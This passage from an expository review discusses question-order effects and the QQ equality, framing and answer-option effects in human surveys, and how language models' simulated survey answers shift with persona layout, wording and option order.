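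If the equality holds, so that the same share of people give different answers to the two questions in both orders, then any gain in "both honest" must equal the loss in "neither honest". Here the gain was 7.3 points and the loss was 7.6.

One poll of this size is weak evidence. The standard error of the difference between 0.221 and 0.225 is about three percentage points, so a match this close was partly luck. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) therefore tested the equality on 72 data sets in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. These were 66 Pew Research Center surveys, four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments, according to Inside Science, a science news service. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. Costello and Watts note in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that most of the data sets had statistically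 significant order effects. The equality still held closely across the collection.

The equality does not hold everywhere. In the baseball poll, 34% gave opposite answers when the question about Rose came first, and only 19% did when the question about Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that interviewers read out background on each player's offence just before asking about him, so the second answer followed new information as well as the first answer. The equality applies only if the first answer alone changes the context. Their explanation is reasonable, though they offered it after the poll was public. Costello and Watts add that the equality does not appear to hold when other questions separate the pair. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, also report that data on how readers perceive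 literature violate it.

### A model made of arrows

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model before they tested it. The model uses the probability rules of quantum theory, but they don't claim anything about physics in the brain. A drawing is enough to explain the model.

We can picture a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1. The question about Clinton has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for their answer, still with length 1. The question about Gore has its own pair of axes, at an angle to Clinton's, so answering about Clinton first can change the chance of a yes about Gore.

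In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the original arrow gives a 70% chance of a yes for Clinton and 96% for Gore, and the two pairs of axes are 45 degrees apart. Whatever a person answers about the first man, the arrow ends up halfway between the yes and no axes for the second. The chance of a yes to the second question is therefore 50% in either order, and the 26-point gap between the two men disappears.

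The equality is easy to see in two dimensions. If the angle between the two yes axes is θ, the angle between the two no axes is also θ, so the chance of switching between yes and no is sin²θ after any first answer and in either order. But a two-dimensional model is too simple for the real poll, where the switching rates depended on the first answer. Of the people who first said Clinton was honest, 8% then said Gore was not, while 38% of those who first said Clinton was not honest then said Gore was.

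The full model allows any number of dimensions, and each answer may occupy a whole region instead of a single axis. The equality still holds. Let S be the arrow, and let A and B stand for the operations of casting its shadow on the yes regions of the two questions. Someone who says yes to A and then no to B goes through the shadows (1 − B)A, and someone who says no and then yes goes through B(1 − A). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves A − B. The two resulting arrows are at right angles, because one lies in the no region for B and the other in the yes region. By Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up, so

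chance of disagreement = |(A − B)S|²

Reversing the order of the questions replaces A − B with B − A, an arrow of the same length that points the opposite way.

This prediction is unusually strict for psychology because it can be tested without fitting any number to the data. The rest of the model is less strict. Whether an answer rises or falls depends on an index of how similar the two questions are, which Wang and Busemeyer compute from the order effects themselves. For Clinton and Gore, the index is 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. They suggest a harder test with three questions, A, B and C. In the two-dimensional version of the model, the indices for A and B and for B and C determine the index for A and C, so the model could predict an order effect before anyone measured it.

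### The same equality from ordinary probability

The 2014 paper treated the result as strong evidence that human judgment follows quantum rules, partly because several conventional models had failed, and challenged others to find one that succeeds. David Kellen and colleagues responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* with a class of models in which people sometimes repeat their previous choice.

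The simplest such model takes one line of algebra. Let c be the share who call Clinton honest when asked about him first, and g the corresponding share for Gore. Suppose that a person repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question independently. The answers can disagree only if the person does not repeat, so

chance of disagreement = (1 − r) × [c(1 − g) + g(1 − c)]

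The equality holds exactly because swapping c and g changes nothing. Repetition still produces an order effect, since it moves the second answer by r times the difference between c and g. Kang (2026) proves this result in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, which also tries the test on a language model, and shows that the two-dimensional arrow model generally cannot reproduce the same pattern of answers. Satisfying the equality is therefore not enough to show that a process is quantum-like.

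For the Clinton–Gore poll, c is 0.535 and g is 0.762, which makes the expression in square brackets 0.482. Setting r to 0.54 gives the observed rate of disagreement. With that value, Clinton should gain about 12 points when asked about second and Gore should lose 12, but Clinton actually gained 5 and Gore lost 9 or 10.

The fit improves if each person's opinions of the two men may be related. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion of each man, and a share d of people think one is honest and the other is not. When asked the second question, a person either repeats their first answer, with probability r, or reports their stored opinion. The chance that the two answers differ is then (1 − r)d, whichever question comes first. With r and d both set to 0.33, the model gives the right rate of disagreement and a shift of about 7 points each way, which is within sampling error of what Gallup found.

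The standard example of the equality is therefore a poll whose results could equally come from a public that makes up its answers on the spot or from one where everyone has a stored opinion of both men and some people like to sound consistent. Wang and Busemeyer regard order effects as evidence that people construct their judgments. They may be right for many questions, but the equality is not further evidence for that view.

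Other polls do count against the repetition model. Repetition can only move two answers towards each other, by equal amounts. In the poll on racial hostility, the answers started at 42% and 46%, so repetition could have moved each by at most 4 or 5 points, one up and one down. Instead, both rose, by 12 and 10 points. Wang and colleagues tested the same prediction across their collection of surveys. If repetition were responsible, the order effects should be proportional to the difference between the two questions' percentages when each was asked first. According to Kang, the correlation was only 0.04.

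Costello and Watts offer a different conventional model, in which people sample from memory when they answer, and items that came up for the first question are more likely to come up again for the second. The equality follows from this model too. In their formula, the shift is the same for both questions, so both answers should rise or both should fall. This fits the racial hostility poll, where the repetition model fails, but not the poll on Clinton and Gore, whose ratings moved in opposite directions.

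Both processes could operate in the same poll, with some people repeating themselves and others being primed. Kang proves that if several processes each satisfy the equality, a population that mixes them does too, provided the mix is the same in both question orders. The equality is therefore nearly useless for identifying which process is at work in any one person.

The equality does rule out some processes. Suppose people repeat a yes more readily than a no, by 20 percentage points. By Kang's formula, the rate of disagreement for two questions like those about Clinton and Gore would then differ by 4 or 5 points between the orders. A gap of that size could easily go undetected in a single Gallup poll, but it should show up if it recurred across dozens of surveys. The equality also limits how a norm of even-handedness can work. In the reporter experiment, that norm apparently led some people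 to admit both groups in one order and refuse both in the other. For the equality to hold, it must remove as many disagreements in one order as in the other, which fairness alone doesn't guarantee.

Costello and Watts also support their approach with experiments on probability estimates. When people estimate the probabilities of two events, of both happening and of at least one happening, their estimates tend to satisfy the addition law of probability, even though other combinations of the same estimates are biased. Costello and Watts's model of noisy sampling predicts this pattern, but the quantum model does not. Because the experiments concern estimates such as the chance of rain, they are only indirect evidence about yes-or-no opinions.

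### Asking the first question again

A more specific problem with the arrow model is how often it predicts that people will contradict themselves. If someone calls Clinton honest and the interviewer immediately repeats the question, the model predicts with certainty that they will call him honest again, because the arrow already lies in the region for that answer. But answering about Gore in between moves the arrow and makes the answer about Clinton uncertain. With two dimensions and an angle that gives the poll's 22% disagreement, about 35% of people would contradict what they had just said about Clinton.

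In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argued that, for a large class of questions, people who answer A, then B, then A again will give the same answer to A both times. They allowed for exceptions. A person who wants a chocolate bar may decline it after a question about losing weight. But a question about weight should hardly change the answer to "Do you like chocolate?" They proved that the standard quantum model cannot produce both these repeated answers and an effect of question order. They did not test whether people repeat their answers, but took it as evident.

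Jerome Busemeyer, who co-wrote the paper, then tested the assumption with Zheng Wang in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They had 325 people answer twelve A-B-A sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. In one sequence, people rated their approval of President Obama, then their satisfaction with the country, then their approval of Obama again. The researchers also had people memorise three-digit numbers to make their first rating harder to recall.

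Many people changed their ratings of A. The change from a person's first rating to their second varied across the twelve sequences, with a standard deviation that averaged about 10 points. This standard deviation was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. The model also predicted that the two ratings of A would agree less closely where A and B were less strongly correlated. This held across the twelve sequences, with a correlation of 0.86.

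The result is hard to interpret. A slider with 101 positions is difficult to set to the same place twice, and people may be unsure of their rating by several points even if nothing intervenes. When people answer a question imprecisely, their ratings will correlate weakly both with their second ratings on the same question and with their ratings on other questions, which could produce much of the 0.86. The wording could also have encouraged participants to take the other issue into account. Before the second rating, they read that they had just thought about that issue, and the question asked what they thought "at this moment".

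Busemeyer and Wang considered a comparison group that would answer A twice in a row, but rejected it because the two answers would be closer together in time and easier to remember. An unrelated question between them would have solved the timing problem and shown how much ratings change when B has nothing to do with A.

Another difficulty is that the dispute began with yes-or-no answers. Busemeyer and Wang's model for rating scales predicts that people will cross the midpoint in no more than about 10% of cases, even when the two questions interfere strongly. If nearly everyone repeated a yes or no, the result would contradict the two-dimensional model but might be consistent with the rating-scale model. Fuyama and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this experiment was still the only one of its kind and that researchers disagreed about what it showed.

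Meanwhile, theorists have changed the model so that it fits either result. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used more general rules for how an answer changes the state of mind, and constructed an example in which question order matters and people always give the same answer when a question is repeated. The example is artificial, because everyone in it gives opposite answers to the two questions, compared with 22% in the Clinton–Gore poll. But it proves that the combination is mathematically possible, which was the point in dispute. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, also accept that the original rule cannot account for people's memory of their earlier answers, and compare three ways of adding that memory to the model.

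Outside quantum models, it is unremarkable that an earlier answer can influence a later one and still be repeated when the first question is asked again, because people remember what they said. A person's answer about Clinton can influence their answer about Gore, and they can still remember and repeat their answer about Clinton. The repeated answer would reveal little about whether they had an opinion of Clinton before the interview, because someone who had made up the first answer on the spot could repeat it just as accurately a minute later.

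## How wording, framing and answer options change human answers

Even when no earlier question influences them, people change their answers if researchers reword the question or offer different answer options. Some rewordings use logically equivalent descriptions, so if one is true, the other must be too. Others bring different considerations to mind. Someone with a settled preference should respond the same way to equivalent descriptions, but may have good reason to answer differently when the new wording raises a new point.

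### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against an imagined disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% preferred the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% preferred the certain programme.

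By the formula for split ballots, somewhere between 50% and 94% of the students would have chosen differently in the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by prospect theory, their theory of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. In 1992 they estimated, from choices about money, that the subjective value of a gain of x is about x to the power 0.88. On that curve, saving 200 lives is worth about 106 and saving 600 about 279. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 is then worth 93, less than the 106 for saving 200 for certain. With deaths, the same curve gives 195 for the certain loss of 400 and 186 for a two-in-three chance of losing 600, so the gamble seems less bad. The theory also says that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but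 this doesn't change which option seems worse, because it increases the certain loss and the gamble in the same proportion.

Neither preference in the disease problem is a mistake on its own. Another of their experiments does identify a wrong answer. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

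Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When the researchers added up the outcomes and offered the two combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. The first group had apparently treated the two choices as separate problems, although the instructions encouraged people to combine them.

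Such effects persisted when real money was at stake. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one participant in ten actually played for the money. In a two-stage game, players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to decide in advance, and 74% chose the $30 option. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same odds in one step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30 option.

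### How large the effect is

The disease problem has replicated well, though the effect was about half its original size. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the first Many Labs project, which ran the same set of experiments on 36 samples, 6,344 people in total. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.60 for the disease problem, compared with 1.13 in the original. When answers are near an even split, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and varied between them no more than would be expected by chance.

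Other large studies give similar figures. A 1999 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger and colleagues found that, on average, 63% of participants chose the certain option when the outcomes were gains and 41% when they were losses. In 2022 Michael DeKay and colleagues varied the number of lives, the probabilities and the order of the options, and replaced human lives with money, animals or crops. The gap averaged about 26 points and appeared in nearly all these variations.

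Researchers agree less about what causes the effect. In the standard wording, the description of the certain programme gives only the 200 people saved or only the 400 who die, while the description of the gamble gives both possible outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions*, attribute part of the effect to such mismatches. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the description of the certain programme included both numbers.

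People may also read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the certain programme better than the gamble, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die", which would make it worse. The two versions would then mean different things to readers. David Mandel reported in 2014 that adding the word "exactly" removed the framing effect. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found a framing effect in 2016 after removing the ambiguity, so the ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of it.

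Another explanation, query theory, is close to the idea that people answer from considerations. It holds that people think of reasons for one option and then for the other, and that the first reasons make later ones harder to think of. The frame influences which option they start with. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that experimentally changing this order reduced the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39, with about 1,700 people in each condition. The order of people's thoughts therefore seems to account for much of the framing effect, but a sizeable effect remains.

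Some other well-known framing effects are small or shrink with experience. People rate minced beef more highly when the label says 75% lean than when it says 25% fat, but Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found in 1988 that the difference shrank once people had tasted the beef. Health campaigns can stress either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. In meta-analyses, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen found a difference in persuasiveness of about 0.1, too small to matter much in practice.

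### Forbidding and not allowing

In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of people said no when asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Among people with an opinion, the figures were 75% and 54%.

According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought that the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. On that view, "forbid" brings an extra consideration to mind, even though forbidding something means the same as not allowing it.

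Bregje Holleman (1999) suggests a simpler explanation in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*. Holleman analysed the correlations between answers to forbid and allow questions about environmental issues and ethnic groups, and concluded that both types of question measure the same attitude, but that people differ in how they convert it into a yes or a no. A later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, came to the same conclusion.

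The published gap in Rugg's survey could appear without anyone's opinion changing. If everyone surveyed were ranked by how strongly they opposed the speeches, the most opposed 75% might say no to allowing them, while only the most opposed 54% would go as far as forbidding them. The 21% in between would say no to both questions. In the four-step account of answering, the wording would then affect only the last step. Neither percentage would be the true level of opposition, since each depends on how much opposition a person needs before giving that answer.

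The effect is well established. Schuman and Presser found it again in the 1970s, and Klein and colleagues found it in most of their samples. A coding error at first greatly exaggerated the effect size in Klein (2014). The 2019 correction gives 0.76, compared with 0.46 for Rugg's survey. Even 0.76 may be too high, because the correction also reports a chi-square of 329 from 6,292 people, which converts to only 0.47 with the formula that reproduces the project's effect size for the disease problem. Both 0.76 and 0.47 are at least as large as the effect in Rugg's survey.

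### Welfare and assistance to the poor

Larger gaps occur when the wording changes what people think about. Since 1984 the General Social Survey has asked some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, fewer than a quarter said too little was spent on welfare, while nearly two-thirds said so about assistance to the poor. This difference of roughly 40 points has been one of the most dependable results in survey research.

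Gregory Huber and Celia Paris showed in 2013 that people think of different programmes when they hear the two phrases. Someone can consistently want more money for homeless shelters and less for cash benefits. The two questions therefore differ in subject as well as wording, and part of the gap is not a context effect. The gap does not show that 40% of Americans have no real view on helping the poor.

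In an experiment published in 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be able to hold a rally, using the same question with different introductions. When the introduction was "given the importance of free speech", 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it was "given the risk of violence". Both concerns are relevant and a person could easily have both, so the introduction probably worked by making one of them more salient. When people heard both arguments, their answers followed their own general values more closely. Public debate usually includes both sides, so experiments that present only one side probably overstate how much framing changes opinion outside surveys.

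### Changing only the answers on offer

An answer scale can change even people's reports of their own behaviour. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the first scale 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% on the second. Few people know exactly how much they watch, so they seem to take the middle of the scale as typical and place themselves around it. Klein and colleagues found almost the same effect size, 0.49 compared with 0.50 in the original study.

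The numbers printed on a scale can also change people's answers. When Schwarz and colleagues asked people in 1991 how successful they had been in life, 34% chose a point in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 10. Only 13% chose the equivalent points when the scale ran from −5 to 5. A zero at the bottom suggests a lack of success, while a negative number suggests failure.

The order of the options has a smaller and less predictable effect. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) found a pattern in results that had seemed contradictory. Any order effect favoured options near the top when people read a list of distinct options themselves, and nearly always favoured those near the end when an interviewer read the list aloud. Krosnick explains this by satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Readers start at the top and may stop at the first reasonable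 option, while listeners don't have time to consider the early options before hearing the next one and remember the last one best. Allyson Holbrook and colleagues later examined 548 experiments on option order in Gallup telephone surveys. The effects again mostly favoured the last option, and they were larger for questions that were hard to understand.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement biases answers more consistently, toward agreement. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another random part of the sample, 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. If both groups are representative, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they received. Krosnick estimates from many studies that this tendency, called acquiescence, adds about 10 percentage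 points to agreement. Acquiescence is partly a stable trait, since people's tendency to acquiesce on one occasion correlates at about 0.75 with their tendency a month later, but only 0.35 after four years.

Offering a middle option also changes the results, because many people who would otherwise pick a side choose it. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, it typically attracted an extra 10% to 20% of respondents. The balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same, so leaving out the middle option would usually not change which side is ahead.

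A "don't know" option similarly attracts respondents. In March 2026 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which countries are superpowers. Half of the respondents got a single open question. The other half were first asked whether there were any superpowers, and only those who said yes were asked to name them. Silver (2026), in *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global 'Superpowers'*, reports that both versions produced the same ranking, with the United States first, then China and Russia. But more people expressed uncertainty in the two-step version, where 23% were unsure at the first question and another 5% at the second.

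Krosnick found that offering a no-opinion option doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable, though it might be expected to remove people who would otherwise guess. Some people who choose the option are ambivalent or want to avoid effort, and when interviewers press them for an opinion, their answers have some predictive value. This is further evidence that the public doesn't divide neatly into people who have opinions and people who invent them.

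### Who changes their answer

Across seven studies that Krosnick reviewed, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reverse, and 10% disagreed with both. Some of these people may have been careless or held a view that neither statement expressed, but those reasons should lead people to disagree with both statements as well as to agree with both. The 12-point difference is therefore a better guide than the 22% to how many were simply inclined to agree.

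Many people also change their answer when they hear a new argument. In some polls, the interviewer asks for an opinion and then presents a point against it. Marshall (2018) notes in *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* that in past studies a third to a half of respondents typically switched. A counterargument is a much stronger intervention than a change of frame, because it gives people new information and perhaps a hint that the interviewer expects them to reconsider.

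Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people contradicted themselves on the disease problem even when they answered both versions within a few minutes. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, people were puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain option in the version about saving lives and the gamble in the version about avoiding deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent.

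Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that people who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible to framing as others when they saw only one frame, but more consistent than others when they saw both. Most likely, they noticed that the two problems were the same and made their answers match. If so, a study that shows people both frames would underestimate how many would answer differently if they saw each frame separately.

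Framing also affects experts. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, 84% of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for lung cancer when they read survival rates, but 50% did when they read the corresponding death rates. Familiarity with the specific decision may reduce framing effects more than expertise does. Simon Gächter and colleagues found that 93% of PhD students registered early for an economics conference when the organisers described the higher late price as a penalty, compared with 67% when they described the lower early price as a discount. Senior economists registered early at about the same rate under both descriptions, perhaps because they had paid many such fees or because the money mattered less to them.

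The effects of answer options depend more clearly on cognitive ability. According to Krosnick, acquiescence and option-order effects are both stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills, as the idea of satisficing predicts.

In 1988, Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman used a series of split-ballot experiments to test whether strong opinions make people less susceptible to these effects. They compared people by how intensely they felt about an issue, how important they considered it and how certain they were. People with weak opinions were no more affected by the order of the options than people with strong ones, and no more likely to acquiesce. The main exception was that people with weaker opinions were more likely to choose the middle option.

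This result fits poorly with the view that context effects come mainly from people who have no opinion. It is less surprising if a strong attitude need not be one-sided. A person can care deeply about abortion and have strong reasons on both sides. In the experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues, earlier questions affected people like this the most. A person can also be certain of their attitude but unsure which of two imperfect answers expresses it.

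### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Asking people to price options instead of choosing between them can reverse their apparent preferences. One bet gives a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. Another gives an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

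Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this preference reversal in 1971 with pairs of bets like these. Of 173 participants, 127 reversed every time they chose the safer bet of a pair, later putting a higher price on the other. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that real payments and better controls would make it disappear, but it persisted. The main cause seems to be that people asked for a price in dollars start from the dollar prize and don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing.

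In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment on MIT students. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. But whatever their digits, nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

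Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. People know that one product is worth more to them than another, but have only a vague idea of either one's dollar value. An arbitrary number can therefore influence the first price they give, and later prices stay in proportion to it. A student who is sure that the keyboard is worth twice as much as the trackball would price them at $20 and $10 if the arbitrary number is $20, and at $50 and $25 if it is $50. Someone who saw only one of these pairs would think the student had definite values in mind. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a person had a particular value in mind before the first question.

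The size of the effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the group's experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. In 2014 they reported a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Arbitrary numbers probably do influence what people will pay, but typically by much less than in the keyboard experiment.

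In contrast, Klein and colleagues found very large effects, from 1.17 to 2.42, when people estimated quantities such as the population of Chicago after reading a number that was far too low or far too high. But the study presented the number as information, for instance by telling people that the true figure was above it. People who know little about Chicago should use such a clue, so these results provide little evidence about how much people are influenced by numbers they know to be irrelevant.

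### What a choice of words reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that many framing effects are reasonable for a similar reason. Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. If someone calls a glass half empty, it was probably full before. In experiments by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003), speakers tended to choose their description according to how full the glass had been earlier, and listeners inferred the earlier level from the description. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

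A made-up example shows how much a frame could reveal. Suppose half of all operations are safer than the usual treatment. Surgeons quote a survival rate for 80% of the safer operations and 40% of the others, and otherwise quote a death rate. A patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that the operation is safer than usual at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, while one who hears a death rate should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. This holds even if the two rates are equivalent, such as 90% survival and 10% mortality, as long as the patient doesn't already know what is normal for such operations.

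The argument fits several other findings. People who taste the beef learn about its quality directly, so they need the label less. A television scale that ends at two and a half hours suggests that few people watch more. In an experiment, the researcher picks the version at random, so the clue is uninformative, but participants don't know that and make an inference that would usually be sound in ordinary conversation.

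The argument works less well for the disease problem. Someone who describes a programme by the lives it saves may be hinting that it is the better choice, and a listener could reasonably take the hint. But people who see both versions get both hints, and Kahneman and Tversky's participants still felt drawn in opposite directions. Information leakage also can't explain why people chose a combination of bets that was worse whatever happened, or why the digits of their social security number affected what they would pay for a keyboard.

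## How a language model's answer depends on its prompt

When a language model simulates people, its answers can change with the same wording, framing and answer options that affect people. They can also change with details that people would hardly notice, such as the letter or number in front of each option.

When a researcher uses a language model to simulate a survey respondent, choices at every step can change the result. For example, the researcher might want to know how a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio would answer a question from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, about how important family is in the nurse's life. The prompt might contain a description of the nurse, the question and the options, which run from "1 = Very important" to "4 = Not important at all", followed by "−1 = Don't know". It might end with an instruction to reply with the label only. The model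 might give "1" a probability of 0.85 and "2" a probability of 0.10. If the software returns "1", the researcher records "very important".

### How the persona is written

A prompt can present the same facts about a person in different forms. *Synthetic Personalities* compared 60 ways of building its simulators of German survey participants, combining three open models, five amounts of information, two layouts, and reasoning switched on or off. One layout was a written summary of the person. The other presented each past question and answer as a turn in a conversation, so that a new question looked like the next one in a long interview.

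The table shows results with the fullest records, which contain 766 answers per person. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. The correlation in brackets measures how well the simulators reproduced who scored higher than whom.

| Model | Summary | Summary, with reasoning | Past answers | Past answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 75.9% (0.49) | 74.3% (0.58) | 76.2% (0.50) | 76.7% (0.59) |
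| Gemma 4 | 72.5% (0.45) | 70.3% (0.53) | 77.3% (0.49) | 78.8% (0.50) |
| Ministral 3 | 65.7% (0.48) | 67.8% (0.51) | 75.5% (0.47) | 75.6% (0.49) |

For Ministral 3 without reasoning, changing the layout raised accuracy by about 10 points. Across the whole grid, going from basic demographics to the full record raised accuracy by only 5 points on average. Ministral's correlation hardly changed with the layout, so the past answers may have helped the model less with telling people apart than with something more general, such as what answers to these questions usually look like. Comparing accuracy with correlation is rough, because the correlation covers only questions with ordered or numerical answers. Even with no information about the person, Qwen 3 reached 65% to 66% accuracy.

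Neither layout was always better. When the prompt contained only the demographics and a quarter of the other answers, the summary gave higher correlations in all three models.

Layout also affects the answers of larger commercial models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-item questionnaire as Lithuanian employees, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the results resembled the real employees' answers. Rewriting the list of facts about each employee as a paragraph changed the models' scores by a median of 0.05 and changed their ranking considerably (the two rankings correlated at 0.51). The paragraph also left out two of the facts, so layout may not explain all of these changes.

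The prompt's instructions and language also affected the answers. In pilot runs, several models mostly chose the middle of the scale until the researchers instructed them to use the full range. Translating the persona and questionnaire from Lithuanian into English changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 scale points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs of the same prompt.

### Wording, labels and position

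Researchers noticed early on that models' survey answers were unstable. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 questions from the World Values Survey to a model in eight differently worded prompts, and the model answered 56.3% of them inconsistently. Most of the changes were small, however, and for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. Another study from this period, summarised in *Synthetic Personalities*, found that GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and preferred an option labelled B to one labelled C 74% of the time. When symbols replaced the letters, it chose the first option 54% of the time.

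In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions and altered each question in ten ways, for instance by adding typing errors, paraphrasing it, reversing the options or removing "don't know". They ran every version 25 times. The prompts included no persona, so the experiment tested how models answer surveys in general. A detailed persona might make answers steadier.

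The clearest result was a recency bias. All nine models chose an option more often when it was last in the list than when it was first. The increase ranged from 5% in one model to more than twentyfold in Llama-3.1-8B. A ratio that large is possible only because the model chose those options less than 5% of the time when they came first. According to Kang, the bias appeared in almost all of the 18 models in the latest version of the study, from 2026, which covers 334,800 interviews. The answer to the question about the nurse's family could therefore change if "very important" moved from the top of the list to the bottom.

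Larger models' answers changed less when a question was altered. Rupprecht and colleagues called a response fully robust if 25 answers to the altered version had exactly the same distribution as 25 answers to the original. With the answer options reversed, this was true of 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and none for the smallest Llama model. For paraphrased questions, the figures were 55%, 66% and 2%, as Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues report in *QSTN* (2025).

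But this measure makes models look more sensitive to the prompt than they are. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and changing the prompt has no effect. Two sets of 25 answers would match exactly only about 19% of the time. Small models answered more randomly even when the prompt stayed the same, so some of their apparent sensitivity is due to chance. The recency bias is better evidence of sensitivity, because chance would not consistently favour the last option across models.

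Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, avoided the problem by always taking each model's most likely answer. They compared questions that have a right answer with questions about opinions and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The table shows how often a model gave its most common answer to a question across versions of the prompt.

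| What changed | Questions with a right answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by near-synonyms | 94% | 93% |
| Instruction in a logically equivalent form | 94% | 93% |
| Spelling mistakes | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 94% | 89% |
| Spacing, capitals and layout | 87% | 74% |
| Labels of the options | 83% | 77% |
| Order of the options | 49% | 33% |

Opinion questions were less stable overall, at 79% compared with 85%. Among changes that kept a question's meaning, changes to how the options appeared mattered most, and replacing one word with another mattered little. If a model can work out the right answer, it can give that answer whatever the layout, but an opinion question without a persona gives it much less to base an answer on.

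The consistency figures for option order are suspiciously low. Some of the questions are school science questions, and a model that can answer them should usually find the right answer wherever it is in the list. The models may have chosen mostly by position, or the scoring may have compared letters without matching them to the rearranged options, which would make a model that always chose the same option seem to keep changing its answer. With four options, either explanation would push consistency towards 25%. Kamal and colleagues describe how they matched substituted labels to their meanings, but for rearranged options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer where there was one. The rest of the table doesn't have this problem.

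### Reading off the answer

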